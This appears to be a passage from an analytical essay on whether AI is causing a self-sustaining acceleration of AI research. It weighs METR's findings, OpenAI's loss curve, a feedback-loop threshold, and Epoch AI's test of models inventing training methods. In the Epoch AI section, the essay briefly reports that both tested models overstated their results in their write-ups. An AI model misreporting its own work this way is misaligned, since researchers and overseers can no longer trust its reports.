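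That leaves research compute, the chips that run experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute when they suddenly have far more ideas to test. In the model behind this argument, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If research compute stays on its old path, labour must rise 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress. If both inputs rise together, doubling each is enough, and the extra labour alone would have made progress only 1.46 times as fast. After accounting for the extra compute in this way, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

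The argument infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do, and only the company's records could confirm it. It matters for the debate about bottlenecks because *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) reasons that extra labour made research twice as fast while compute growth did not accelerate. Davidson takes this to rule out the view that scarce experiments stop extra labour from helping at all. If Anthropic did expand its research compute to match, the doubling no longer rules that view out. Davidson and Tadepalli disagree about one number, the growth rate of Anthropic's research compute since late 2025.

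A one-time change in training could also explain a speed-up, without more chips or better agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread of short posts, nostalgebraist responded to METR's findings by looking at each company's public scores separately. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough in 2024. Anthropic's speed-up could have come from the same change in training, made a year later.

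This fits METR's view that something other than AI probably helped in late 2025. It does not account for METR's judgement that AI is the main reason the faster pace has lasted, but the reasons for that judgement are redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's line should keep its new slope until the gains from reasoning training run out.

### OpenAI's loss record

Two and a half weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI published a different kind of record. A base model, before any further training, assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should share this measure and use it to set common safety standards.

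According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right continuation a 37% chance would have a loss of 0.99, and one that always gave it a 47% chance would have a loss of 0.76.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

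A larger training run lowers the loss even if the method is unchanged, so hardware could explain part of the drop, as could accumulated human work. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model behind the first big drop as two years of research arriving at once. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the backlog of ideas and then used computing power that had been available before it had a method worth scaling.

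A backlog of unused improvements can make research appear to accelerate when it hasn't. Suppose researchers find improvements at a constant pace, but for two years the company puts none of them into a finished model. If it then applies them all over the next six months, along with the new ones found in that time, the models gain two and a half years of progress in six months. The measured pace is then five times the actual pace of research.

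The old slope is also a low baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. The test set is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the published figures don't correct for this, the old slope and the ratio of seven may both be wrong, though a change made in 2024 would not by itself cause a drop in 2026.

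Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss breaks its trend while two broader capability indices, including the Epoch index, do not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use several pieces of output. Conversely, Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss could therefore mean a much smaller change in the growth of the software level.

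The backlog explanation seems the better default for OpenAI's curve, since it accounts for both the long flat stretch and the sudden fall. It also fits Pachocki's forecast that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come "as soon as 2027", which suggests that it had not begun when he wrote. A company can use up a backlog only once, so if this explanation is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again.

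### The threshold of 15% per point

In September 2026, two months before these findings, Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the loop itself. In their basic model, better algorithms affect further progress through two paths. One is direct, since past progress can make the next idea easier or harder to find. The other is the core loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of each path is the product of the elasticities along it. The two strengths add up to the total elasticity, which has to exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

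For example, suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.8%. The core loop then has a strength of 0.4. If the direct path has a strength of 0.5, the total is 0.9 and growth slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and the 0.8% rises to 1.2%, the core loop's strength rises to 0.6 and the total to 1.1. Because the model multiplies the elasticities, one low elasticity weakens the whole loop.

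The researchers then expressed the condition in points on the Epoch index. Acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point of capability raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimated from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would multiply productivity by about 4, while a 9% gain would multiply it by about 2.4.

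At 9%, the loop is at 60% of the 15% threshold and behaves like one with r at 0.6. If chips and staff keep growing steadily, the multiplier from the section on returns to research is 1/(1 − 0.6), so software eventually grows 2.5 times as fast as it would without the feedback. This makes METR's result less surprising, because a doubled pace is about what a loop below the threshold should produce.

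Cunningham and colleagues stress that the 9% is a rough calculation and that the return has been rising lately, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Anthropic's newer figures allow a rough update. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's index now rises by about 29 points a year, and staff have said informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Even if that whole twelvefold gain had come in the past year, productivity would have risen by only 9% per point. To clear the threshold over the last six months, productivity would have had to rise in that time from about 1.6 to 12 times its level without AI.

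This update mixes two versions of the index and relies on people's impressions of their own productivity, but it suggests that the loop could still be below the threshold even when people report very large gains. The estimate of the threshold could also be wrong, because it depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and historical estimates of that vary widely.

The paper also distinguishes narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI might become much better at optimising research benchmarks without becoming much better at other valuable work. METR's twofold figure covers well-specified tasks, so it may reflect only this narrow kind of acceleration. The feedback loop requires only the capabilities that lead to better algorithms, but finding those algorithms may take more than skill at optimisation.

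### Can AI invent a training method?

Epoch AI tested this link directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised, which the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

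The result casts some doubt on the most enthusiastic reading of the evidence. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human researchers at AI research within a couple of years, possibly within months, and expects superintelligence by 2030. Until a few months earlier, Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. Patel changed the forecast mainly because of progress in mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

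Patel admits that this progress has favoured problems with checkable answers, and quotes Ord's observation that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields. But Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research, because an AI company mainly wants a training method that works, even if no one can explain why, whereas mathematicians want understanding as well as settled conjectures. Patel adds that many of the ideas behind the Transformer were published before 2017. One AI researcher believes someone could have invented it two years earlier through the kind of persistent search and recombination that current models excel at.

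The comparison leaves out the resources needed to check a result. A computer can verify a finished proof with little compute, while a company may have to train a large model to find out whether a method works at scale. Epoch AI's task had a clear measure of success, which should have suited the models by Patel's argument, but they still recovered little of the gain. However, a single task is a small sample, and a company can benefit from hundreds of minor improvements without any one agent inventing a major method. Patel also cites OpenAI's figures on the top 10% of its researchers by AI use, whose use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer. That is evidence of demand for small improvements, but spending doesn't measure how much the research produced.

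### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws the strongest conclusion from METR's assessment. She estimates how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, which have not sped up, so software must be improving two to three times as fast. Software progress also depends on experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and compute has not sped up, labour must rise by the square of the software gain, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff describe.

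More capable AI speeds up researchers, who then produce still more capable AI. Naively extrapolating this feedback gives superintelligence within a year, but it assumes that the loop is above the 15% threshold, which is the point in dispute. If the first doubling of the pace needed a tenfold gain in labour, a second would need roughly another tenfold gain. At 9% a point, that is 27 more points of capability, or about 11 months at Anthropic's current rate. Ideas also get harder to find over those 27 points. Below the threshold, this slows research by more than the extra labour speeds it up, unless the company adds chips or staff.

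Davidson separates two conclusions that Cotra's headline combines. METR's result is strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than Davidson had expected, because AI is already better at this research and improving faster. It is only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. A modest rise in capability has produced a lot of extra research labour, so the link between the two is much stronger than Davidson thought. But limits on experiments could still constrain progress later, and some methods may help only with larger stocks of chips. Davidson thinks progress may or may not keep accelerating after full automation. Even if it doesn't, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and thinks society could not handle that.

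The energy and technology writer Ramez Naam had titled a September 2026 essay with the sceptics' question, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* METR's doubled pace is a partial answer, since research at one leading company seems to have sped up a great deal and AI is probably a large part of the reason. But the doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because the late arrival of reasoning training, extra research compute and a feedback loop at 60% of the threshold would each make the pace rise and then level off.

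Anthropic's own safety policy doesn't make this distinction. One of its thresholds is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In a securities filing in early November, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. This rule is sensible for a cautious company, because a doubled pace is dangerous whatever comes next. But in the table at the start of this section, both loops meet the threshold on the first day, and the weaker one then falls below it.

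### Measurements that would separate the two cases

The upper end of METR's confidence interval for the speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, is almost 1.9 times the lower end. In the opening table, the paces for exponents of 1.2 and 0.8 differ by a factor of 1.7 after two doublings of the software level and 2.3 after three. Measurements as precise as METR's would therefore need about three doublings to tell the two exponents apart. With fixed chips and staff, that takes 10 to 16 months. If chips and staff are growing, outsiders would also need to know how much research compute and staff grew over the same months, to subtract the effect.

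Several other measurements could give an earlier answer.

| Measurement | One-time speed-up | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity gained per point of capability | Stays below about 15% | Rises above 15% and stays there |
| OpenAI's loss once any backlog is used up | Falls more slowly again | Keeps falling at least as fast |
| Progress of teams with better agents but no extra chips | Speeds up briefly, then slows | Speeds up with each new agent |
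| Tests like Epoch AI's, with methods new to each model | Models recover a small, flat share of the gain | The share rises with each model |

For the first row, a company could run a trial instead of relying on engineers' impressions. When a new model is ready, randomly chosen teams would keep the old one for a month, and the company would compare how many useful improvements each group found. Repeating this with each release would show whether the return per point is rising. The trial would also test METR's 80% figure, because it would separate the effect of better AI from everything else that changed. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a related figure, the share of technical advances that AI produces.

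The loss record is the easiest measure to follow from outside, but it doesn't capture progress from the later stages of training, and a company could move its effort there from pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this limitation in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Both companies have now released figures they used to keep secret, and the most useful addition would be the growth of each company's research compute since late 2025.
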